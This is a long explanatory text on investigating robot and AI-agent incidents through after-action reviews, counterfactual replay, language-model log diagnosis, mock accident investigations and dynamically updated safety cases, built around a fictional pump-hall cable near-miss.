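The percentages are also large partly because of how the experimenters calculated them. A rise of 7 points is a gain of 70% for someone who started at 10 and 35% for someone who started at 20. People selected for a low first score also tend to do better the second time, because some of them were unlucky the first time. That would raise all three figures in the row but wouldn't explain the differences between them.

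The experiment also does not show that the formats are equally good. With about 22 people per format, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two formats only if the difference was at least about 0.86 standard deviations, which is more than the average benefit of debriefing at all in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's data.

A more basic problem is that all three groups had a review. Dallas and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have improved because they grew more familiar with the simulation. A fourth group that spent the same time on an unrelated task instead of a review would have shown how much people improve through practice alone. The change of map could also explain the improvement, though the experimenters tried to correct for the different driving times.

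The paper also has smaller problems with its numbers. It reports 130 degrees of freedom for a paired test, which compares each person's two scores, but a paired test on 66 people has 65. The figure of 130 fits a test that treats the two missions as if different people had supervised them. A proper paired test might well give a stronger result, so this mistake probably doesn't undermine the finding that performance rose. The paper reports 32 people in the group with high initial awareness, but its test implies 38, which is also the number needed for a total of 66. It also doesn't explain how it combined takeover time, where less is better, and correct flagging decisions, where more is better, into one performance score.

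The sessions also differed from the debriefs in the meta-analyses. An experimenter told people what they should have done, and the procedure as described includes no discussion to help them work it out themselves. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli would probably have excluded such sessions as passive feedback. The experiment therefore gives little information about reviews in which the supervisor actively participates.

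### A review method for AI decisions

A group at Oregon State University turned the after-action review into a method for assessing an AI system, which they named AAR/AI. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, introduced it for people who know the task but are not AI specialists. A facilitator leads one or more assessors through seven steps:

1. The facilitator explains the task and its rules.
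2. The facilitator explains what the AI is trying to achieve.
3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what should have happened.
4. An assessor states what did happen.
5. An assessor suggests why.
6. An assessor writes down what to learn from that decision.
7. After the last decision, an assessor draws lessons from all of them together.

In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tried the method in two qualitative studies. Participants said it helped them organise their thoughts, and they considered the AI from a wide range of perspectives. When they could see the AI's predictions of future events, they could show that some were false.

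Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, then ran a controlled experiment with 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a course in AI. They assigned them by coin flip to work with or without AAR/AI. Everyone watched an AI lose a strategy game and looked for faults in its reasoning at two points. Both groups saw the same diagram of the moves the AI had considered, the results it predicted and its estimated chances of winning.

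The diagram contained ten known faults. In one, the AI predicted two new soldiers of a certain type from a building that could produce only one per round. The faults had arisen naturally, but the experimenters exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice.

The AAR/AI group had to finish each row of the diagram before moving on. For every problem, they explained what was wrong, why it had happened and what they would change. They could also label the problem. The other group explored the diagram freely.

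| Average result | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Score for finding the ten faults (maximum 1) | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Score for reporting only real faults (maximum 1) | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The method helped people find more faults without making their reports less accurate. Their average score for finding faults was about three times that of people who didn't use it. Khanna and colleagues write that users were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability.

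Even with the method, people missed most of the faults, and most of their reports were wrong. They also spent longer on the task, so some of the benefit may come from the extra time. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the questions, the fixed order and the labels. It measured whether people found faults. Nobody repaired the AI or worked with it again afterward, so the experiment doesn't show that the next game would have gone better.

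The pump-hall crew could still use the method with little effort. The leader would stop the replay at 10:42:10, when the cable is 3 m ahead, and ask everyone to write down what the robot should detect and do. The group would then see the log entry "path clear" and discuss how it differs from their answers. Doing this for every decision in an hour-long mission would take far too long. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues combine AAR/AI with visual displays to make it practical in more complex settings.

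### Replay tools for human-robot teams

The US Army has its own tool for teams with robotic vehicles, the Global After-Action Review Technology (GAART). Dallas and colleagues say it shows the mission from above, with statistics and overlays of planned paths, vehicle movements and the use of technology. Brewer and colleagues planned to use it in studies after Fort Carson. Dallas and colleagues argue that high-level displays may not capture the details of a robot's behaviour and decisions, and they designed their enhanced replay to capture them. In the pump hall, a map from above would show robot 1 driving towards the cable, but it would not show the filter throwing away the points.

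*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built to let people ask questions about an AI's behaviour. The tool is designed for a person and an AI who build a house together in the video game Minecraft. The reviewer sees two synchronised videos, one from the person's viewpoint and one from the AI's. Marks on the timeline show where the AI made decisions, so the reviewer can jump to the moments when its behaviour changed.

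A chat window beside the videos connects to GPT-4, a language model. With each question, the tool sends the model a description of the mission and the AI, a log of events, and the current time in the video. For example, if the AI keeps chopping wood when the person already has enough, the reviewer can pause the video at that point and ask which phase of its plan the AI was in. The model doesn't receive the video, so it can't use anything that appears only there. Its answers may be wrong even when the log is complete, which is a reason to check them against the log entries.

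Gu and colleagues did not report testing the tool on people, but they proposed a study in which participants would build a house three times, with or without the tool after each attempt. The experimenters would introduce faults into the AI to see whether participants noticed them. The study could show whether the tool helps. To find out whether the language model adds anything, the experimenters would also need a group that had the videos and the timeline but no chat window.

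## Can the record show why something happened?

In their review, the pump-hall crew agreed on three causes for the cable event: the filter, robot 2's request and a cable that nobody had mentioned. They haven't yet shown that removing any of these would have changed the outcome.

The log is a good source for what happened, such as Robot 1 driving to within about 2 m of a cable before the supervisor took over. It is also a good source for what the software computed, because it contains the six discarded laser points and the estimate that the path was clear. But it can't directly show what would have prevented the close call, because it covers only the mission that took place.

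Even the first two answers can be incomplete. NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity broke its rotor blades on its last flight on Mars, in January 2024. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), flight data showed that the navigation system ran out of surface features to track about 20 seconds after take-off. Photographs indicated that the helicopter then landed with too much sideways speed. Investigators think the hard landing on a sandy slope tipped the helicopter and overloaded the blades, but they say other scenarios also fit the data.

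The Tempe crash shows how easily people can get the third answer wrong. Removing the software's one-second delay before braking would not alone have stopped the car in time, even though the delay looks like an obvious cause. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 m from the pedestrian. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and stopping from 43 mph at that rate takes about 27 m. The NTSB likewise reports that the situation was already beyond the software's braking limits.

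Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and the pedestrian's known positions. Uber reported that the new software recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked early enough to prevent the crash. Uber had made many changes to the system by the end of its reviews, so the simulation doesn't show which changes made the difference. The developers also already knew about the event, as with later versions of Waymo's software.

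### Rerunning a mission with one change

Counterfactual replay means rerunning a recorded mission with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. The crew could test the filter like this:

1. They restore a simulated robot to its logged state at 10:42:10.00, when it was 3 m from the cable, with the same software and settings. They leave out the supervisor's takeover.
2. They feed the original software the recorded scans and check that it discards the same six points. If it doesn't, they have restored the state incorrectly or the log lacks something.
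3. They replace the filter, change nothing else, and let the robot drive on from the same moment.
4. They run both versions many times with random sensor noise, because a single stop could be luck.
5. They compare how often each version stops before the cable.

Suppose the robot stops in 18 of 20 runs with the new filter and 3 of 20 with the old one. The estimated effect of the new filter is 90% − 15%, or 75 percentage points, give or take about 20. If the crew hadn't rerun the old version, they would have credited the new filter with all 90%.

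Once the new filter makes the simulated robot brake, the simulator has to generate artificial scans, so the crew should check the simulator against a real test. For example, they could hang cables across a closed-off route and compare the distances at which the real and simulated robots detect them. If the simulator makes thin cables too easy to detect, the new filter will look better than it is.

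Rerunning the robots' software doesn't show how people would have reacted. Someone in the hall might have reacted differently if the robot had behaved differently, as might the drivers around Waymo's test cars. A rerun also can't show whether pausing robot 2 would have helped the supervisor. To find that out, the crew would need several people who don't know about the cable to supervise a simulated mission, with the pause switched on for a random half of them.

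Changing one thing at a time can also hide a cause. *Robot Accident Investigation*, by Winfield and colleagues, describes a fictional woman, Rose, who falls from a chair at home. Her care robot fails to raise the alarm because it is too far away to hear her, disinfectant has damaged its sensors, and its link to the home's communication hub has failed. Rose has also forgotten her alarm bracelet, which relies on the same hub. Repairing the sensors alone would not have produced an alarm, because the failed link would still have blocked it. Someone who tested only that repair might conclude that the disinfectant was harmless.

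Winfield and colleagues analyse the case with why-because analysis, a method from Ladkin and colleagues. Investigators draw a graph that links events to their causes, including things that should have happened but didn't. They check each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. If nobody knows the answer, they still need a replay. The graph also helps them see which repairs they need to test together.

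### The RoboTIPS mock accidents

The British research project RoboTIPS staged accidents to test an investigation process and its robot recorder, the ethical black box. In a pilot at Bristol Robotics Laboratory in April 2022, volunteers acted out a version of Rose's fall with a Pepper robot. Two Oxford researchers, who hadn't been told the scenario, inspected the scene and the robot, read its log and interviewed the participants. Winfield (2022) reports in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* that they correctly worked out the robot's role, although the testimony was "not always reliable". In the full version that July, an accident investigation expert and a robot safety expert also correctly worked out the robot's role.

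The second case, in June 2023, concerned a girl's attachment to a robot dog. A software virus had changed the dog's behaviour, and the girl had become distressed. For ethical reasons, the organisers staged only the investigation. The investigators used testimony and the dog's log to find the cause of the misbehaviour. They needed people's accounts to learn how the girl felt, because a log of the dog's behaviour can't show that.

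A third case, the most detailed, comes from *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). In February 2024, a volunteer playing a warehouse worker, Paul, wore a powered exoskeleton that helped him lift boxes. In the story, Paul argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on alone, and a box falls on his face. Carl Macrae, a professor who had co-written the project's investigation framework, led the investigation with Jack Hughes.

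| Question | Log | Witnesses | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | No arm movement, but no data from the muscle sensors | Mike said yes and Paul said no | Unresolved |
| Why did the box fall? | Every value dropped to zero | Paul said the exoskeleton stopped responding, and a manager suspected his emotional state | The exoskeleton lost power |
| Why was Paul working alone? | Nothing | He had ignored advice to take a break and hadn't waited for a new supervisor | He broke the safety rules |

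The log helped the investigators choose between Paul's explanation for the falling box and the manager's. It was less useful for the scuffle than it looks. A fault had stopped the recorder from saving data from the muscle sensors, and the recorder took only one sample a second. A push can take less than a second, so the absence of arm movement in the log is weak evidence that Paul didn't push.

The zeros could mean that the exoskeleton lost power or that the recorder failed, so Winfield and colleagues recommend adding "still running" entries, which they call a heartbeat. They also call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss, which is less convincing. The organisers knew the exoskeleton had lost power because they had disconnected it themselves, but investigators of a real accident would need other evidence to rule out a faulty recorder.

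The investigators said afterwards that they should have read the log before the interviews to ask more specific questions. They also warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. Even if the interviewer reads the log first, witnesses should still give their accounts before seeing it, as in an after-action review.

These exercises show that investigators can combine a robot's log with testimony to reach a correct answer. No second team investigated the same accident without the log, so the exercises don't measure how much it improved the answer.

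### Language models as log analysts

The exoskeleton's investigators found its data hard to interpret and wanted a tool to plot it or play it back. Another option is to give the log to a language model, and Gu and colleagues summarise some early attempts. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that people preferred a language model's explanations of a robot's behaviour to rule-based ones. That same year, González-Santamarta and colleagues gave a model the logs of an autonomous robot but had serious problems with accuracy. In 2024, Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues built a system that retrieved relevant log entries before answering. Its explanations were easy to follow but not consistently accurate.

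Current models are much more capable, but a clear explanation can still be wrong. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore tests explanations by counterfactual replay. Canale and Soulis used software agents rather than robots. These fairly small language models handled refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. The researchers kept 62 runs, averaging 66 steps each, in which an agent had failed a task that it usually failed.

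A second model, the diagnoser, read the record of the whole run. It was told that the agent had failed, but not why. It had to choose one step and one replacement action, and it couldn't send the agent any advice. The experimenters restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue from there. They did this five times, then ran five more trials from the same point using the agent's own action. The score was the difference between the two success rates.

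This comparison matters because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When the experimenters replayed the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the comparison, readers could have attributed such successes to a diagnoser that contributed nothing.

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because of a missing or incomplete email. The diagnosers disagreed about the remedy:

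| Proposed change | Success with the change | Success without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Pay a larger refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The refund made things worse, although it was only one step away from the most successful correction. Five runs is also a small sample for judging a single diagnosis. Even if a change had no effect, a gap as large as 3 of 5 against 0 of 5 would appear about one time in six.

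The 13 diagnosers scored between 32.3 and 51.3 points across all 62 failures. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest, but no difference between models was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, but rose to 47.4 points when allowed to reason at greater length. For five of the failures, no model repaired any of the continuations.

Agreement with other models did not reliably predict which model gave the best repairs. On 87% of the failures, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models named most often. That was the highest rate of any diagnoser, but Astra ranked eighth on repairs. A model can also give a different answer when asked again. GPT-6 Luna picked the same step in two separate attempts only 74% of the time.

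A repair can succeed without correcting the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Correcting either step can produce the right payment. Similarly, the supervisor's takeover kept the robot from hitting the cable, but the lack of an earlier takeover wasn't why the robot failed to detect the cable.

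A model that explains failures well may not be good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had four of the models watch the runs step by step, without knowing how they would end, and intervene at most once. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when diagnosing failures but only 30.6 when supervising live on the same failures. The other three models showed no clear difference, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

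These results don't transfer directly to the pump hall. Canale and Soulis could restore their shop exactly, but nobody can restore the air, dust and people in a real hall. The diagnosers also got a complete text record of the agent's actions, while a robot's log includes thousands of laser scans. For now, the crew could ask a model to suggest several possible causes and cite the log entries that support each one. Someone should then check those entries and test the promising suggestions by replay.

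### The robot's account of itself

The robot could also assess its own mission. Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, describe a framework for robots that answer questions before, during and after a task. Ideally, the robot could work out afterwards why it had failed and what would have happened if it had acted differently. Their demonstration was far simpler. A small humanoid robot gave its chance of completing a dance as 0.9, danced successfully, and then gave 0.917. The change fits an average in which the first estimate counts as five earlier attempts:

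(5 × 0.9 + 1) / 6 = 0.917

Frasca and colleagues acknowledge that this number doesn't account for the surroundings, even though a robot may do well in an open space and badly in a cluttered one. They suggest using simulation to estimate performance in new conditions, but the simulated objects would have to behave like real ones.

The robot would also have to account for takeovers. Otherwise, it would count the cable mission as a success and raise its estimate of what it can do alone.

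A robot that explains its actions in words needs the same scrutiny. In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues warn that an explanation produced after the event may not match the process that led to the decision. They also worry that investigators and judges will trust a machine's account more than a person's. Manufacturers may have their own interests. Salvini and colleagues cite a carmaker that sets a drowsiness alarm to go off at the first possible sign, to reduce its liability.

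If robot 1 could explain why it drove on, it would probably say that the path was clear. That would accurately report its estimates but be wrong about the hall. The estimate, the decision and the explanation all depend on the same filtered data, so their agreement isn't evidence that the path was clear. The crew needs data from before the filter or from outside the robot, such as the raw scans, the camera pictures, robot 2's map or a tape measurement.

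People's accounts of robots also need to be interpreted. Salvini and colleagues report that people tend to describe social robots as if they had feelings or intentions, for example as shy. An interviewer who hears that a robot "didn't want" to move should ask what it did, such as whether it stopped, turned or failed to respond.

### Looking beyond the robot and its supervisor

Replaying robot 1's software might confirm that the filter was at fault, but it can't show why someone chose that filter or why nobody knew about the cable. Investigators can use causal analysis based on systems theory (CAST), which Leveson developed, for such questions. It treats an accident as a failure of control in a whole system, including managers and regulators as well as machines and operators.

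Investigators first describe the loss and the hazard behind it. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls whom and what information comes back. For each part, they ask what it was responsible for, how it contributed to the loss, and why its actions made sense at the time. They then look for problems that affect several parts, such as poor communication or gradual changes in practice, before they recommend improvements.

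The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash isn't a CAST analysis, but it contains much of the evidence that one would need:

| Part of the system | What weakened control | Later change or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | One person both watched the road and reported unusual events | Two people per car, with at most four hours a shift in the driver's seat |
| Uber's organisation | No separate safety division | A safety department, with training and operational safety independent of development |
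| City of Tempe | Brickwork in the median looked like a path, although signs prohibited crossing | The city replaced the bricks with rocks and added signs |
| State of Arizona | No safety-focused approval process for testing | The NTSB recommended one |

Fortune (2019) reported the missing safety division and noted that General Motors' Cruise used two safety drivers at the time. Volvo's own collision-avoidance system, a possible backup, was designed to switch off during automated testing. Investigators could not have found most of this in the driving software's log, so they needed staffing records, company policies, interviews and a visit to the road.

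In the pump hall, a similar search might show that the engineer had made the filter stricter after complaints about false stops. It might also show that contractors reported their work to a maintenance office that had no contact with the robot crew. If so, a better filter would reduce the danger from cables, but the crew would still not know about an open floor hatch.

This wider search can turn up a long list of contributing conditions for almost any accident, and investigators can't rerun an organisation 20 times to see which ones mattered. They can still check specific links. If the maintenance office had a note about the cable an hour before the mission, a shared list of work in the hall could have warned the crew. If the contractor told nobody, the list would not have included the cable, and the crew might have found it only by walking the route.

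## How does a finding change the assurance case?

The pump-hall crew now has a definite finding for the safety engineers. Robot 1's filter discarded the laser points from the cable, and the filter failed in 17 of 20 simulated reruns. The engineers have to work out how this affects the argument that the robots are safe.

People may act on a finding while the safety case stays as it was. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* illustrates this kind of gap with two copies of the same pages from a Boeing 757 handbook, one clean and one with the pilots' annotations.

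### From finding to revision

Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a five-step procedure. Engineers recognise a challenge to the safety case, express it as a challenge to particular elements of the argument, trace its effects, decide what to do, and repair the argument.

A finding such as "There was a problem with a cable" doesn't identify which part of the argument to question, so the engineers restate it as a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. Rebutting defeaters challenge a claim, undermining defeaters challenge evidence, and undercutting defeaters challenge the step from the evidence to the claim.

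The finding about the cable rebuts the sub-claim about stopping and undercuts the step from the stopping trials to that sub-claim. It doesn't undermine the trial report, so the engineers need to run trials with other objects. If somebody had misread the tape measure in the original trials, the engineers would need to repeat them.

Next, they trace the defeater through the diagram. Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads upward to every claim that relies on it. Doubt about context or an assumption also spreads downward, because sub-claims inherit the context and assumptions of the claims above them. For example, if half the lights in the hall failed, the context "one lit hall" would be wrong and every sub-claim beneath it would be in question. The cable finding casts doubt on the stopping sub-claim, and that doubt spreads up to the top claim.

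A finding that the robots fail to stop also affects the takeover sub-claim, although no arrow in the diagram connects the two. The more often the robots fail to stop, the more often the supervisor has to take over. Kelly and McDermid warn that a diagram records only some of the dependencies in a safety case, so engineers have to look for the others.

This tracing deliberately marks everything the finding might affect, and an engineer then decides what it does affect. Kelly and McDermid recommend writing down the reason for each "no impact" decision. Without that record, nobody can later tell whether an engineer cleared an element or everyone overlooked it.

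How much a finding weakens a claim depends on what else supports that claim. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a reactor's protection system must respond within 5 seconds. Software analysis gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. The engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The tests still support the 5-second claim with plenty of margin, so the engineers could accept a weaker argument or postpone repairing it. Kelly and McDermid think that rerunning the analysis with a corrected tool is probably best. If the new result were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would change the lower-level claim based on the analysis and leave the 5-second claim alone.

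The pump-hall engineers have less other evidence to rely on, because nothing else supports the stopping sub-claim and nobody has tested takeovers. One missed cable doesn't break the allowance of 10 late or missed detections per 1,000 obstacles, but that allowance is an average, and the robots could meet it while nearly always missing one type of obstacle. If 1 obstacle in 500 is a cable, missing 85% of cables adds fewer than 2 failures per 1,000. With the 2 per 1,000 from the trials, the total would still be below the warning threshold of 5.

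### Choosing a response

Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether engineers can weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. Ratiu and colleagues also include changes to the system and its operation. For a supervised machine, engineers could also change the supervisor's procedure.

| Response | In the pump hall | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the system | Install a filter that keeps points from thin objects | The robots may stop for dust, and the old stopping trials no longer match the software |
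| Narrow the operating domain | Use only routes that someone has just walked | Someone may rush the walk |
| Change the supervisor's procedure | Let only one robot move at a time | Rounds take about twice as long |
| Weaken the claim | Claim that the robots stop only for thicker obstacles | Thin objects need another safeguard |
| Add evidence | Hang cables across a closed-off route and test the robots | The trials may reveal further failures |
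| Reject the defeater, with reasons | Reject the suggestion that the scanner can't pick up cables, because the raw scan contains six points from one | A mistaken rejection leaves a real fault in place |

Each repair is also a change, so the engineers have to trace its side effects in the same way. Weakening the claim needs particular care because it is the easiest repair, and rewording a sentence can make the diagram correct again without making the hall any safer.

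### When can the engineers close a defeater?

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposed a stricter approach to assurance cases, in which engineers search systematically for defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that engineers must either refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt, and that the top claim lacks support until they have dealt with all of them.

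That rule is harder to follow after deployment than before, because a new defeater can remove support from the top claim of the assurance case while the machine is in use. Several defeaters may also appear at once, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a way to address the most significant ones first.

Assurance 2.0 also uses side claims, which justify a step in the argument. For the pump hall, a side claim might have been that the trial objects represent the obstacles in the hall. Writing that down might have led someone to think of cables. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) identifies limited automation as a weakness of the approach, along with difficulties in measuring confidence, managing residual doubts and handling defeaters in practice.

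Engineers also need a consistent way to record what they decided. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues reviewed 46 papers for *Defeater Cards* (2026) and found that several defeaters in the literature were too vague to use, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." They designed a form to record what a defeater challenges, why it matters, who assessed it, when and where it applies, and how to respond. The form also has fields for status, disagreements and remaining risk.

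One of their sample cards concerns a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio position reports to avoid other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the drone may switch between "avoid" and "ignore". The card lists glare, partial cloud and radar clutter as possible causes, but the proposed remedy only keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. A reader can spot this mismatch because the causes and the remedy are on the same page. The card records that the remedy isn't available on every airframe and leaves the defeater open.

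People can still fill in a form dishonestly. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which engineers record many minor defeaters and omit the serious ones to make the case look robust. One precaution is to have someone who didn't work on the repair approve the closure. In the pump hall, the software engineer who wrote the new filter shouldn't be the one to declare the filter problem solved.

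### When should operation stop?

Closing a defeater may take weeks, so the operator may have to decide whether to send the robots out again before it is closed. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) bases this decision on a target level of safety, which sets the highest acceptable risk. If the estimated risk rises but stays below the target, the operator can improve a safeguard or accept the risk. If it exceeds the target, operation should stop.

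Suppose the target for the pump hall is at most 2 collisions per 1,000 missions. Over 1,000 missions, the robots would have 20 collisions without the supervisor, who prevents 19 of them, leaving 1. If the number of would-be collisions rises to 30 and the supervisor is equally reliable, the estimate becomes 1.5 collisions and the robots can continue. If it rises to 50, the estimate becomes 2.5 and the robots should stop.

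One cable barely changes such an estimate, but the engineers know the fault is still in the software, so they shouldn't wait for more cables. A better rule is to stop the robots when a known fault leaves the top claim without adequate support and no restriction available that day makes up for it. Robot 2 uses the same filter, there may be other cables, and nobody has shown that supervisors take over reliably. Both robots should therefore stop. They could resume the next day if someone walks the routes first and only one robot moves at a time.

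Ratiu and colleagues describe restrictions that range from lower speeds to grounding a whole fleet. They also note that the time available depends on the fleet's size. If a fault appears once in 10,000 hours, it will occur about once in 14 years with two robots that each run for an hour a day. In a fleet of 2,000 cars that each drive for 10 hours a day, it will occur twice a day.

### Safety cases that change with the data

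In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Habli proposed making such updates a continuing part of safety work. Habli describes a cycle of identifying the uncertain parts of the argument, monitoring them, analysing the data, and responding.

Two of Habli's example rules lead to very different responses. One automatically removes a branch of the argument when an assumption behind it, such as a limit on traffic density, fails. The other gives an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls too low. The automatic rule is quicker, but it could leave a smaller diagram that looks complete, so the tool would also have to flag any claims the removed branch supported.

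Denney and colleagues later separated updates during missions from updates between them. They also colour each claim green, orange or red according to confidence. Under their strict rule, a claim turns red as soon as one of its sub-claims does. Under the permissive rule, it turns red only if none of the other sub-claims is green. As listed, the permissive rules give no colour to a claim with one red and one green sub-claim, which is what the pump hall would have if only the takeover sub-claim were sound. (Turning data into a degree of confidence raises problems of its own.)

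Ratiu and colleagues treat the use of safety performance indicators (SPIs) as an argument that also needs support. The top claim in their pattern is that the SPIs keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three sub-claims support it:

- The SPIs cover the safety case sufficiently.
- People collect and analyse violations in time.
- People respond adequately, by updating the safety case and its indicators, the way the product operates, or the product itself.

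Defeaters can challenge this argument too, such as that a response may come too late or not work. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" to detect such failures. One triggers when an indicator is violated again before anyone has finished analysing its previous violation, a sign that the team can't keep up. Another detects further violations after a response. If a robot missed a second cable after the filter update, the crew should count that both as another missed obstacle and as evidence against the repair. The pattern is early work, and Ratiu and colleagues left its validation for later.

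NASA's Troupe project, which is developing a group of rovers that map their surroundings together, connected an assurance case to a working machine. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, starts with a hazard from the assurance case, that a rover's estimate of its own position may be wrong. Two safeguards were supposed to catch 99% of large position errors before they could distort that estimate.

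The engineers wrote requirements for these safeguards in a restricted form of English that software can translate into logic. Other tools then generated monitoring programs for the rover, and the ground-control screens displayed the results. In a test, the experimenters left one rover on a table for a minute, moved it around, and took it off the table twice.

One monitor reported violations when the position and speed estimates became implausible. Another tracked the quality score of the position data, which never became critical after startup, so anyone watching only that score would have missed the problem. The experiment did not test whether the safeguards catch 99% of large errors. To test that, the engineers would need to count both the large errors and how many of them the safeguards caught. The measurements reached only the ground-control screens, and Sljivo and colleagues left feeding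 them into the assurance case for future work.

### Regenerating the argument

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that covers design, operation and later changes. Their example is a robot that visits four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. It slows down above one radiation level and halts above a higher one, and in both modes it ignores the operator's commands.

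The framework uses tags to show the state of each claim. "DeferredEvidence" means the evidence is missing, postponed or under review again. If a monitor detects a failed assumption, the claim also gets the tag "Reopened" and a link to the log. After a software update or a persistent alert, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They prioritize repairs by safety importance and the estimated cost of new evidence, then choose proof, simulation or manual review for each claim. When they have the new evidence, they change the tag to "EvidenceProvided" and increase the version number.

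Abeywickrama and colleagues have built part of the design stage. Engineers write properties the robot should have, such as always slowing down in warning-level radiation. Whenever they save the file, a plugin runs a model checker, a program that examines every state a mathematical model of the robot can reach. The plugin then rebuilds the argument, with a sub-claim for each property and the latest result as its evidence. People still add the tags by hand, and the monitors and automatic impact analysis are future work.

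### How much should a tool do by itself?

Supporters of automation want to keep the evidence up to date as the machine changes. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* that claims and their evidence may no longer match if nobody reruns the checks after a change. Their tools translate structured requirements into formal checks, run them, and insert the results into the assurance case. They say the update can be fully automatic unless the requirements change. The tools also link each requirement to its result, and people often lose that link when they copy results by hand.

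The main objection is that a tool can keep the evidence up to date even when the reasoning has failed. Suppose the pump-hall engineers automate their stopping trials in simulation. After every software update, the tool would add a new report showing that the robots stop for boxes, posts and dummies, but none of the trials would test whether they stop for a cable.

The nuclear robot is another example. In the model, the robot halts where it is when radiation becomes critical, but Abeywickrama and colleagues call this mode "immediate withdrawal" elsewhere in their paper. The difference matters in a radiation hot spot, where a robot that halts stays exposed. The model checker can confirm that the robot halts, but a person has to notice the mismatch and decide which behaviour is safer.

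Kelly and McDermid likewise hold that a tool can't assess the impact of a change mechanically and can only prompt an engineer to consider every possible effect. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports Leveson's criticism that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people seek evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. A tool that reruns only the checks people expect to pass would make it easier to find such evidence.

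Scoring confidence automatically doesn't remove the problem. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) notes that existing quantitative methods can't account for defeaters, and proposes one that can. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose letting AI models draft specifications but having people or tools check them independently. There is little field evidence to settle the dispute. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which concerns robots that work beside people, describes practical applications of dynamic safety cases as scarce.

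*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes ENTRUST, a method for software that reconfigures itself. Engineers set the requirements and build part of the assurance case before deployment. During operation, the software automatically checks possible configurations, selects one and adds the missing evidence. In one example, an underwater vehicle must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements every 10 m within an energy limit. If a sensor's rate changes and the software can't find a suitable configuration within 2 seconds, the vehicle stops and waits until the software finds one or a person sends new instructions.

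People therefore approve the limits in advance rather than each change, which suits a vehicle that can't contact its operators during a mission. The pump-hall robots come back after every round, so a person can approve each major change to their safety case. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which automation handles low-impact claims and people handle high-stakes ones. It is hard to tell the two kinds apart, since a small adjustment to a noise filter could easily be mistaken for low-impact.

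A safer arrangement for the pump hall would let the tool reopen any claim and restrict the robots by itself, but require a person to close the claim and lift the restriction. A false alarm would then take up a few hours of the crew's time, while a mistaken closure could send a faulty robot back to work.

### The cable argument, before and after

Suppose the engineers install the new filter as software 4.3 and test it on a closed-off route. It detects a cable within 3 m in 46 of 50 passes. That is a large improvement, but the failure rate is still 80 in 1,000, far above the allowance of 10 in 1,000, so the engineers can't restore the old claim. They limit it to obstacles at least 5 cm thick, the thickness of the thinnest post in the original trials, and rely on the route walk to remove thinner ones.

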